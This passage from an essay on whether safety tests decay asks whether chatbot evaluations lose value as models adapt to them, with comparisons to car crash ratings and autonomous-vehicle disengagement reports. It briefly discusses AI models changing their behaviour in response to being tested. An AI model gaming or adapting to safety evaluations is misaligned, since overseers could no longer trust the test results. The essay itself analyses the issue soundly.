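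The counterexamples have limits too. An image-recognition program, like a car body, could not change its behavior in response to being tested, and no law made its release depend on the result. Safety tests for chatbots lack these advantages, so it is reasonable to expect many of them to decay. But decay is not as automatic as Gasser and colleagues suggest when they write that models absorb the lessons of an evaluation during the evaluation itself. A model's parameters do not normally change while a tester questions it. Lasting adaptation comes later, if the developer trains the model on the results, which the developer can choose not to do.

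Regular review is worthwhile even if safety measures don't inevitably decay, because reviewers can renew a test that still works. The side-crash rating would probably have passed a review in 2011, when researchers compared it with road deaths. California's disengagement reports would have had trouble passing a review years before the state dropped them.
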